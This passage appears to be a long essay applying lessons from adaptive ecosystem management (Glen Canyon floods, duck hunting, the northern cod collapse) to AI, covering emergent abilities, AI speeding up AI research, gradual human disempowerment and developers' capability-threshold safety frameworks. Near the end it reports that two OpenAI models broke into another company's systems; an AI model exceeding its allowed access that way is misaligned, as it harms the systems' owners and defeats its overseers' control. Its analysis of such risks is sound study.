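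The 61 articles are less than 5 per cent of the 1,336, but this isn't a success rate, because many of the others only discussed theory. The search also missed projects that nobody had written up and those that used another name for the method. A further 58 articles described projects that were just starting, some of which may have succeeded later. The drop from 54 projects to 13 is more informative, because all 54 were supposed to put adaptive management into practice.

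### Why plans stall

Walters gave four reasons for the failures. The first was that managers kept modelling when they should have been testing. In seven of his cases, a simple model built in a workshop led to years of investment in more detailed ones, apparently in the belief that enough detail would reveal the best policy.

Adding detail to a model can make its predictions worse, because errors in the inputs can compound. Suppose a fish population model calculates the number of young per adult by multiplying egg production by three survival rates. If each of the four numbers is 20 per cent too high, the result is more than double the true value.

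A model can also fit the past well and still be wrong about the future. The lake trout of Lake Michigan, Holling's example of a hidden loss of resilience, collapsed while fishing and sea lampreys were both increasing sharply. A model in which fishing caused the collapse and one in which lampreys did can both fit the record, but they give different predictions about whether killing lampreys would bring the trout back. More data from the same period would not help much, because the two causes rose together.

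Walters still thought modelling worthwhile for ruling things out. On the Kootenai River in the north-western United States and Canada, white sturgeon stopped producing enough young after Libby Dam was built. The model showed that the loss of backwater habitat would have caused the failure many years earlier than it happened, and the loss of nutrients several years later. Reduced summer flows fitted the timing. This spared managers from spending money on two remedies that would probably not have helped.

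His second reason was cost and risk. Restoring seasonal high flows on a river such as the Colorado would lose several million dollars' worth of electricity a year at each dam. Walters accepted that some tests are too dangerous. For example, to find out whether fishing or the environment drives Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have to allow heavy fishing to continue while the stock was falling.

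But he thought people often compared the cost of a test with the cost of carrying on as before, when carrying on might not be possible for long. Nuclear power plants on the Hudson River draw in fish larvae with their cooling water. An experiment that coordinated the plants' refuelling shutdowns, to alternate years of many larval deaths with years of few, would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could cost a billion. If there was even a 10 per cent chance that a court would order the towers, the expected cost of refusing the experiment was 100 million. But the experiment might have shown that the towers were necessary, so it would not have removed all of that risk.

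The third reason was self-interest. Agency staff often believed that admitting uncertainty would lose them credibility. Scientists argued that the process they studied had to be understood first. Delay was often the rational choice for officials, because an experiment brings immediate complaints, while the harm from waiting comes later, perhaps under a successor. Westgate and colleagues found that articles reporting adaptive management received no more citations than other articles in the same journals, so academic scientists had no obvious career reason to take it up.

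Walters gives the Columbia River as an example of a missed opportunity. Dam operators there released extra water each spring to speed young salmon to the sea, which cost more than 40 million dollars a year in lost power. Because they did this every year, while hatcheries, habitat and ocean conditions were also changing, nobody could tell whether it worked. Releasing the water only in some years would have cost less and made its effect easier to detect.

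The fourth reason was conflicts of value, and Walters thought the hardest were now between different environmental aims. In the Florida Everglades, snail kites had become abundant in an artificial pool that restoration would alter. Officials are tempted to compromise in such cases, but a compromise works only if the ecosystem responds gradually. At Libby Dam, a modest spring flood might be large enough to harm the valuable trout fishery but too small for the sturgeon to spawn. The sturgeon's poor response might then convince people that floods don't work.

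Craig Allen and Lance Gunderson reached a similar diagnosis in *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management* (2011), which describes nine ways programmes fail. Some programmes leave out the people a policy affects, suppress surprising results, or keep discussing and planning without ever acting. In others, managers learn something but policy stays the same. Allen and Gunderson also thought that the method suits only some kinds of resource management, and that people had applied it to problems it does not suit. More persuasion or better leadership would not fix a programme that misapplies the method in this way.

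In *Lessons from Active Adaptive Management Experience*, Holling mostly blamed lobbies, including environmental ones, which oppose tests of their preferred policies. He called it a failure of implementation, not of understanding. That seems too generous to the method. In Walters's halibut case, the design failed because the informative test was too risky for anyone to run, and thresholds create many more such cases. Walters thought the worst situations were those with an irreversible treatment. He suggested looking for a reversible treatment that imitates it, as the refuelling schedule would have imitated cooling towers on the Hudson.

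### Floods below Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, traps the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the Grand Canyon. Without new sand and the floods that piled it up, the canyon's beaches wore away. For a week in spring 1996, the operators released about 1,270 cubic metres of water a second to rebuild the beaches. Walters saw this widely publicized flood as important evidence that officials could gain from dealing openly with uncertainty.

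Beaches grew within days, but many eroded over the following months. The flood also showed that its planners had been wrong to assume that sand from tributaries collected on the river bed for years, ready for a flood to lift it. David Rubin, David Topping and colleagues reported in *Recent Sediment Studies Refute Glen Canyon Dam Hypothesis* (2002) that ordinary dam releases carried most of this sand away within months. Much of the sand on the new beaches had come from the lower parts of existing ones. Later floods, in November 2004 and March 2008, therefore came soon after tributaries had delivered fresh sand. In 2012 the government adopted a rule that allows a flood whenever enough sand has arrived, and has used it several times since.

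So the managers formed a hypothesis, tested it, found it wrong and changed the policy, much as Holling and Walters had intended. The rule came sixteen years after the first flood. The 2008 flood also had an unplanned effect. Young rainbow trout survived unusually well afterward, and trout compete with and eat the humpback chub, a threatened native fish that lives downstream.

Managers had already tried removing trout from the chub's main habitat between 2003 and 2006. Trout numbers there fell by about 90%, and the chub increased. But trout were also declining in a stretch of river where nobody had removed them, and drought had warmed the water, which probably helped the chub. Managers therefore could not tell how much of the recovery was due to the removals. Westgate and colleagues point out that Glen Canyon has only one dam and one river, so nobody can compare a treated canyon with an untreated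 one.

Donovan, Bair and colleagues (2026), in *Timing, uncertainty, and opportunity cost*, asked whether a different experiment would be worth its cost. In May, June and July, operators would hold the river high for three days to draw young trout into the shallows, then drop it sharply for six hours to strand them. The lost electricity would cost between 250,000 and 650,000 dollars a year, depending on energy prices, and nobody knows whether the flows would kill 10 per cent of the young trout or 50 per cent.

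The researchers modelled a manager who must keep the number of adult chub above 4,000 over the next twenty years, with 90 per cent confidence, at the lowest cost. The manager can also send crews to remove adult trout, for about 450,000 dollars a year. Removal is usually the better choice against rainbow trout, because the manager can wait to see whether it is needed. The flows are more useful against brown trout, which are spreading and do about seven times as much harm per fish. In that case, the manager would use the flows about every other year.

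An analysis of the brown trout case compared two ways of learning how well the flows work. It assumed that each year of flows has a one-in-three chance of giving a definitive answer.

| Plan | Average time to an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flows every year | about 3 years | costs more than not experimenting, at every energy price considered |
| Flows only in the one year in four with the most young trout | about 12 years | saves 7.5% if a year of flows costs $350,000, and 23% if it costs $250,000 |

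The savings are measured against the 1.6 million dollar total for the best plan without an experiment, so they come to about 120,000 and 370,000 dollars. At higher energy prices, the slower plan loses money too. The faster plan fails partly because it protects the chub so well that the manager has little use for the experiment's result.

Donovan and colleagues found that the chub would stay safe under either plan, even if the flows worked as badly as anyone feared. The uncertainty here is about a remedy, and testing it moves the system away from danger, whereas in the lake experiments described earlier, learning about a threshold meant moving towards it. Managers can therefore often test how well they could pull back from a threshold, even when testing where it lies is too risky.

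### Ducks

The longest-running project in Westgate and colleagues' list sets the rules for duck hunting in the United States. It met all six of their criteria and, by their count, had been running for 25 years. It took its present form in 1995, when the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted what it calls adaptive harvest management, starting with mallards.

Biologists had argued for years about whether hunting adds to the number of ducks that die or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway, and about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Two answers to each question gave four models, which the Service began by treating as equally likely. Each year the models predict the next spring's population, survey crews count the birds from the air, and the models that predicted better get more weight. A calculation based on the new weights then recommends one of a few sets of hunting rules, from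 restrictive to liberal.

One year's survey provides little evidence about which model is right. Suppose that one model predicts 8 million mallards, another predicts 7.4 million, the survey finds 7.5 million, and the typical error is half a million. A manager who had thought the two models equally likely would now give the second a weight of 62 per cent. But there is a survey every year, and each update starts from the previous year's weights. Over time, the weights moved strongly towards the models in which crowding has a weak effect on breeding. The evidence about hunting has been less decisive.

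One reason is that the programme is passive adaptive management, and since 1997 the liberal rules have nearly always looked best. Because the rules have seldom changed, they provide little contrast between heavy and light hunting. The spring releases on the Columbia had the same problem. Deliberately alternating liberal and restrictive rules would have answered the question sooner, but it would have meant giving up some hunting seasons.

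The mallard hunting programme has lasted partly through luck. The aerial surveys began decades earlier, so nobody had to find money for new monitoring. Regulators already had to set hunting rules every year, so they had a regular date for using what they had learned. They also agreed on an objective in advance, so the annual argument no longer mixed biology with values. A bad year does limited harm, because mallards breed quickly and the next year's rules can be stricter. No known threshold lies close to the levels at which people hunt mallards, so the programme's success is not evidence that adaptive management can find one.

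### Northern cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador had many of the same advantages. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977, when it extended its waters to 200 nautical miles. Government scientists assessed the stock every year, and the minister of fisheries set a quota after considering their advice. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery because so few cod were left. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

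The scientists had two main indicators. A research survey sampled the sea with the same kind of net each autumn, but its results varied widely from year to year. The catch rates of commercial trawlers were steadier and suggested that the stock was growing through much of the 1980s. But crews were getting better at finding fish, and the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals.

A simple case shows why catch rates can mislead. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes is spread evenly over 100 fishing grounds. As the stock shrinks, the fish abandon some grounds but stay just as dense on the others. Boats go only where the fish are, and the quota is 200 tonnes a year.

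| Stock, in tonnes | Grounds with fish | Tonnes per ground | Share of the stock that the quota takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 40% |
| 250 | 25 | 10 | 80% |

The catch per hour is the same in all three rows. Even a manager who applied Bayes' rule to it perfectly would see no reason to cut the quota until almost no fish were left. The beehives in an earlier section posed a similar problem, since the bees kept their temperature steady while the colony shrank. Walters warned in 1997 that catch rates tend to make a stock look larger and more productive than it is, and that adding other data, such as fish ages, does not correct this. He and Jean-Jacques Maguire had reached the same conclusion about the cod in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (1996), where they urged governments to keep paying for independent surveys even when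 the surveys seem to add little.

Misleading data were only part of the failure. Inshore fishers complained in the mid-1980s that their catches were falling, and by 1989 the scientists had realized that they had overestimated the stock. The usual target would have meant a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants and emptied villages. Failing to act adequately on correct information is one of the nine failures Allen and Gunderson list.

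Nobody ran the cod fishery as a formal adaptive management project. Westgate and colleagues found no fishery described as one, although Walters had started with fisheries. But the yearly cycle of measuring, updating and setting a quota is close to passive adaptive management. It lacked rival models that managers could have tested against the data, such as one in which catch rates stay high while the stock falls.

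### Management that uses thresholds

None of these programmes set out to manage a threshold. *Embracing Thresholds for Better Environmental Management* (Kelly, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 51 programmes that dealt with systems known to have one. Some managers were trying to avoid crossing the threshold, and others were trying to restore a system that had already crossed it. The review judged success by what happened to the ecosystem. Success was more common in smaller systems, when managers monitored routinely, and when they explicitly took the threshold into account.

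*Using Ecological Thresholds to Inform Resource Management* presents Florida Bay as a success. Changes in land use upstream made the bay saltier from the 1970s, and in the late 1980s much of its seagrass died. Algal blooms followed and fish declined. The water authority later set a minimum flow of fresh water. When the flow drops below it, farms and towns upstream may not divert any more. Staff also track the condition of the seagrass, which lets them check whether the limit is set at the right level. The article reports a large improvement. In 2015, however, a drought made the bay very salty again and seagrass died over a wide area, so the rule did not protect the bay in an extreme year.

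Adaptive management went less well in the sagebrush rangelands of the Great Basin, in the western United States. Researchers had identified thresholds for overgrazing, fire and invasive grasses and translated them into simple signs, such as the amount of bare ground between plants, but overgrazing continued.

Kelly and colleagues call their findings powerful evidence that information about thresholds is useful for policy. The three associations don't show that monitoring or explicit thresholds caused the successes. System size may explain part of the pattern. Suppose that 24 systems are small and 24 are large, and that three-quarters of the small ones and a quarter of the large ones succeed, whether or not they are monitored. If the small systems are monitored more often, monitored systems will have a higher success rate even though monitoring has no effect.

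| | Small systems | Large systems | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 20 | 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Not monitored | 4 | 20 | 8 of 24 (33%) |

Monitored systems succeed twice as often as unmonitored ones because small systems are easier both to monitor and to manage. Money and public support could also link monitoring to success, since a community that pays for monitoring will probably also pay for repairs.

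Explicit thresholds may be a sign that managers already understood the system. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* recommends acting at a preset level only where people know with great certainty how the system will respond, such as burning or mowing a grassland once shrubs cover a certain share of it. If managers follow that advice, they will use thresholds mainly on the easier problems. A system can also stay in its regime because it was never close to shifting. A manager who kept a lake clear with a strict limit would count as a success even if the lake had no tipping point.

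Separating these explanations would require introducing explicit thresholds in some of a set of similar lakes, preferably chosen at random, and comparing the results. With thresholds, managers decide in advance what will count as a reason to act, which is a good practical argument for using them in the meantime. The researchers who stopped an algal bloom in Michigan had done this. *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* describes a looser version that managers have used for more than 25 years. They set upper and lower "thresholds of potential concern" for an indicator, based on how much it naturally varies. When the indicator crosses one, they act or investigate further, and they revise the levels as they learn. These levels need not match any real tipping point, so managers can set them without knowing where one is.

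### What the successes had in common

The three programmes differed less in their science than in what happened to the results.

| | Glen Canyon floods | Duck hunting | Northern cod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the driver | one dam operator, under federal rules | federal and state regulators | one minister |
| Chances to adjust | a flood in some years | every year | every year |
| Main evidence | surveys of sand and fish | counts independent of hunting | partly the fishery's own catch rates |
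| Rival explanations stated in advance | some | four models | one best estimate |
| Response to an unwelcome result | new timing, after several years | stricter rules follow from an agreed calculation | a much smaller cut than the evidence called for |

The cod fishery had control over the driver and a yearly decision, but these were evidently not enough. It lacked three things that the duck programme had: a trustworthy measure that did not depend on the fishing itself, a rival model that could have exposed the error, and a commitment to act on bad news. Neither these three cases, which were chosen for their fame, nor Kelly and colleagues' 51 can prove that these conditions made the difference. But each condition has a clear mechanism, and the stalled plans that Walters described usually lacked at least one.

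The managers of duck hunting and of the floods also had time. They could repair the damage from a poor hunting season or a badly timed flood, so they could learn over decades. The cod managers had about three years between realizing their mistake and closing the fishery. Where a shift may be hard to reverse, managers need independent measurements and an agreed response in place before the trouble starts, and their safest experiments are tests of the remedy.

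## Does AI bring changes of this kind?

A regime shift changes the rule that a system follows, usually because a feedback takes over. AI has advanced very quickly, but speed alone does not make a regime shift. A quantity that doubles every year follows the same rule throughout, and people who know the rule can plan for it. Three changes that people expect from AI might be regime shifts.

| | Sudden gains in ability | AI speeding up AI research | Dependence on AI |
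|---|---|---|---|
| State | how well a model does a task | the pace of AI progress | people's influence over the economy, culture and government |
| Driver | computing power, data and training methods | how much of the research AI systems do | the share of work and decisions that people hand to AI |
| Feedback | none needed | better AI finds the next improvement sooner | people lose skills and bargaining power, which makes the next handover easier |
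| Supposed threshold | a size of model at which the ability appears | the point where each gain leads to another at least as large | a level of dependence that nobody has specified |

### Sudden gains in ability

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Models generally improve with more data and computing power. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did far better. They called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

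Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the jumps appear with all-or-nothing measures, while the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. An all-or-nothing measure would, for example, count a 20-step task as failed if the model made a single mistake.

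| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first ten percentage points of improvement in each step barely change the overall success rate, but the next nine raise it from 12 to 82 per cent. Someone who had measured the individual steps would have seen the change coming.

This probably explains many of the jumps, but they could still do harm. A program that is almost right may not run at all, so the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters.

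Researchers have also found abrupt changes that are harder to attribute to scoring. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This happened as a particular mechanism formed inside the model. The review also describes the view that a model does no better than chance on a difficult task until its loss, the average error of its predictions, falls below a critical value. Developers can forecast the loss of their next model fairly well, but if this view is right, they learn the critical value for a new task only after some model has passed it.

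Researchers still disagree about the sudden gains in large language models' abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the gains as real and inherently hard to predict. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the rival argument that they follow from a predictable improvement in how models use examples, together with training in following instructions.

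Whether recent AI progress looks steady or sudden depends on the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, a rise close to the pace since 2024. Progress looks like a jump on ARC-AGI-3, in which AI systems must work out unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5 per cent in March 2026, 30.2 per cent on 24 July and 62.7 per cent on 3 September, on its like-for-like setup.

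If the ARC-AGI-3 score is treated as a success rate, the odds of success were about 1 to 199 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They rose about 86-fold in the roughly four months to 24 July, or about threefold each month, and about fourfold in the next six weeks, a slightly slower rate. Three scores are too few to establish a curve, but these fit very fast, steady improvement at least as well as they fit the crossing of a threshold over the summer.

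By the criteria used for ecosystems, most sudden gains in AI abilities look like a steep but continuous response. They also show no sign of hysteresis, since a developer who goes back to a smaller model gets its weaker abilities again. Developers can usually withhold or withdraw a model that turns out to be too capable, but they cannot recall the copies if they have published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

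### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them, so a better model may help produce the next one sooner. This feedback is often called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people.

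Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask when an acceleration would sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing. Their calculation follows the feedback round in three steps:

- A more capable model adds to the company's research effort, by an unknown amount.
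- More research effort makes training more efficient. Both have roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort seems to bring about 1 per cent more efficiency.
- More efficient training makes models more capable. Each extra 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index.

One extra point on the index therefore leads to another full point if it raises research effort by about 15 per cent. To check whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with a recent Claude model. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so each point had raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain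 itself.

At 9 per cent, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point more, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The total levels off at about two and a half points, but at 15 per cent it would never stop growing.

The calculation is rough. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for the first step, and they expect the benefit per point to be rising. The required benefit is uncertain too. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, with the same gains in efficiency, each point would have to add about 23 per cent.

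In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold and shows why it might be hard to see. His "reproduction number" compares how strongly a gain in ability speeds up later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small gain fades over successive generations of models if the number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

Progress does not suddenly speed up when the reproduction number passes 1. Suppose that without any feedback a small gain would lose about 63 per cent of its effect in a year, and that an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. Burtsev's equation then implies that the gain takes nearly 11 years to double if the reproduction number is 1.1, and about 16 months if it is 2. A company could therefore pass the threshold and see nothing unusual for some time. It could also progress very fast below the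 threshold just by spending more.

In this model, small gains fade more and more slowly as the number approaches 1, which is the critical slowing down that ecologists look for. But a company has only a few generations of AI systems in which to measure this slowing, and its staff, methods and computing power change with each generation.

Measuring one company may also miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results and departing staff. Together they reach 1.1, although neither would pass 1 alone.

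Burtsev adds that the acceleration may be temporary, because the difficulty of research can increase faster than AI improves it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that abilities cannot grow without limit in a finite time unless the delay for each improvement to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August 2026 the company said it did not believe AI had yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's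 index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

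The acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the trend had stepped up once and was otherwise unchanged. This may be why Epoch's index looks steady. If so, a change of pace can be well under way inside a company without showing in the public record.

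Even a real doubling would not show that the threshold has been crossed, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model the pace of progress would eventually double and stay there if each point led to half a point more. Recent self-reports suggest the feedback may be stronger than that. Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for an earlier model. If the newer model scored less than five points higher, their reported productivity rose by more than 15 per cent a point. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people who work faster may still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

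A direct test would hold staff and computing power constant and measure whether progress still sped up, but companies in a race have little reason to run it. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. He also reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

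A company partly controls the driver, because it could weaken the feedback by keeping its AI systems out of research. Doing so might bring the pace back down, but the company would keep the abilities it had already gained, and its competitors could carry on.

### Dependence that is hard to undo

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a change that could happen without a sudden advance in AI. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and carry out orders. In the United States, for example, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to workers for over a century. If AI does more of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as firms and governments keep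 choosing whatever works best or costs least.

Several feedbacks could reinforce the change. People who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, which leaves employers more reliant on AI. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits lobbying for rules that favour AI. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues already do.

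The effect on training could produce hysteresis by itself. Suppose a skilled worker costs 100 a year while most firms employ people, because colleges and senior staff teach the skill. Once most firms have switched to AI, the courses close and hiring someone for the same work costs 160. If AI does the job for 130, an industry that still employs people will keep them, and one that has switched will stay with AI. Firms switch when the price of AI falls below 100 but don't switch back until it rises above 160, a gap like the one between the lake's two thresholds.

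Those numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues name no threshold. They call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", a conclusion they reach by argument rather than measurement. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and how much widely consumed content people still create. These could show the direction of change, but nobody knows what levels would be dangerous. Ordinary statistics might look reassuring throughout. In the milder version of their scenario, the economy grows and people stay wealthy while losing influence, much as Lake Michigan's trout catches stayed high while the stock was losing resilience.

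Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, comes even closer to Holling's idea of resilience. She suggests that smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, could wear down society's ability to absorb shocks until one more shock causes a collapse. She cites ecological work on critical transitions but does not say where any threshold would lie. Her main illustration is an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. This scenario shows how such harms might combine, but it is not evidence of how likely they are to do so.

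Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedbacks that make matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organize against it, and such resistance can slow or reverse a change. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that people would have to resist with the same economic and political influence that they were losing, and that some remedies shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things but would depend more on the state. The disagreement depends on whether the damping feedbacks are stronger than the reinforcing ones, and neither side has measured them.

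Other critics doubt that the driver will change quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology changes fast. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog essay, argues similarly that developing AI faster does not remove the obstacles to using it.

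Some evidence supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Much of the earlier period preceded the most capable systems, so the survey is better evidence of how slowly firms adopt AI than of what AI will eventually do.

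Slow adoption would give governments more time, but it doesn't rule out a regime shift, because a critical transition needs only a driver that keeps rising. A slow driver can even be harder to deal with because people can't reverse it quickly either, as Biggs and colleagues found with shoreline building. Slow adoption is stronger evidence against shifts that speed alone would cause, such as workers losing their jobs faster than they can retrain. If AI research accelerates, that danger depends on whether the acceleration reaches the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think it may first bring narrow gains in software and mathematics, where systems can easily check their own answers.

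### Where the comparison with ecosystems fails

Even if one of these thresholds exists, some of the methods that help with lakes will not work for AI. Carpenter could propose damaging a few lakes to learn about many others, and the Michigan researchers had a second lake for comparison. There is only one world economy and one AI industry. Researchers can make some comparisons between countries, professions and companies that adopt AI at different speeds, but these groups use many of the same models, hire from one another and compete in the same markets, so a country that holds back is a poor control for one that doesn't.

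With AI, the driver also comes from inside the system, whereas people add phosphorus to the lake from outside. Profits from today's models pay for the next ones, and the models do part of the research. Anyone who wants to reduce the driver has to act on companies and governments that are gaining wealth or power from it.

People also react to a policy before it takes effect. A developer who expects a limit on training can hurry to finish a large model first, whereas a lake does not change this year because a phosphorus limit starts next year. Forecasts can also change what people do. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. If students abandon a profession because they expect AI to take it over, the resulting shortage of workers makes the forecast more likely to come true. A warning that leads to restraint may later look like a false alarm.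 In both cases, the record won't show clearly whether the original forecast was right.

There are also no earlier shifts of the same kind to learn from, so nobody can give a detector such as TipPFN the examples it needs or work out how often it would be wrong. Older technologies offer partial precedents, but they suggest different outcomes. The slow spread of electricity suggests that AI adoption would take decades, while governments that live on oil revenue suggest what may happen when a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes. None involved a technology that could take over the research that improved it.

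## Does AI governance already work this way, and what does its record show?

AI developers have never been through a shift of this kind, but they have a few years' experience of setting limits in advance and dealing with failures. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. These safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

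The frameworks follow roughly the same steps as the management of a lake.

| Step | Lake manager | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide in advance when to act | a level of phosphorus | a capability threshold |
| Monitor | water samples | tests of each model, and checks on what models do in use |
| Respond | reduce loading | add safeguards, restrict access or pause training |
| Revise | update beliefs about the lake | rewrite the framework |

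### Thresholds in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", the company does not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

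OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines Critical ability in cybersecurity as either of two abilities. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. This definition is closer to the "thresholds of potential concern" that some ecosystem managers use than to a tipping point, because a model can meet it without any abrupt change.

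OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model rated Critical. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In November the company released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

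Reaching the highest threshold therefore led to more safeguards and a delay of about a month, as the framework allows. OpenAI also acted before it was sure, which is sensible when a missed warning could do more harm than a false alarm. But people can disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported experts' view that two earlier OpenAI models, which had just broken into another company's systems, might already have passed a level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause. OpenAI did not rate them Critical. Whether they reached that level depends on what counts as a well-protected target, and on whether to assess one copy of a model or hundreds working together. By contrast, people may argue about where to set a lake's phosphorus limit, but they can usually agree on whether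 the lake has exceeded it.

It also matters who makes the assessment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### A pledge under competitive pressure

In early versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* says the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would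 set the pace and the world might be less safe.

This argument goes further than ordinary free-riding because it implies that restraint can raise the total risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and two less careful ones have a 3 per cent chance each. The total risk is about 7 per cent. If the careful developer stops, the risk falls to about 6 per cent. Stopping raises the total risk only if the other two then become more reckless. At 4 per cent each, for example, the total would be about 8 per cent. So the argument requires a careful developer at the front to make the others safer, perhaps through its research or its influence on laws. That effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

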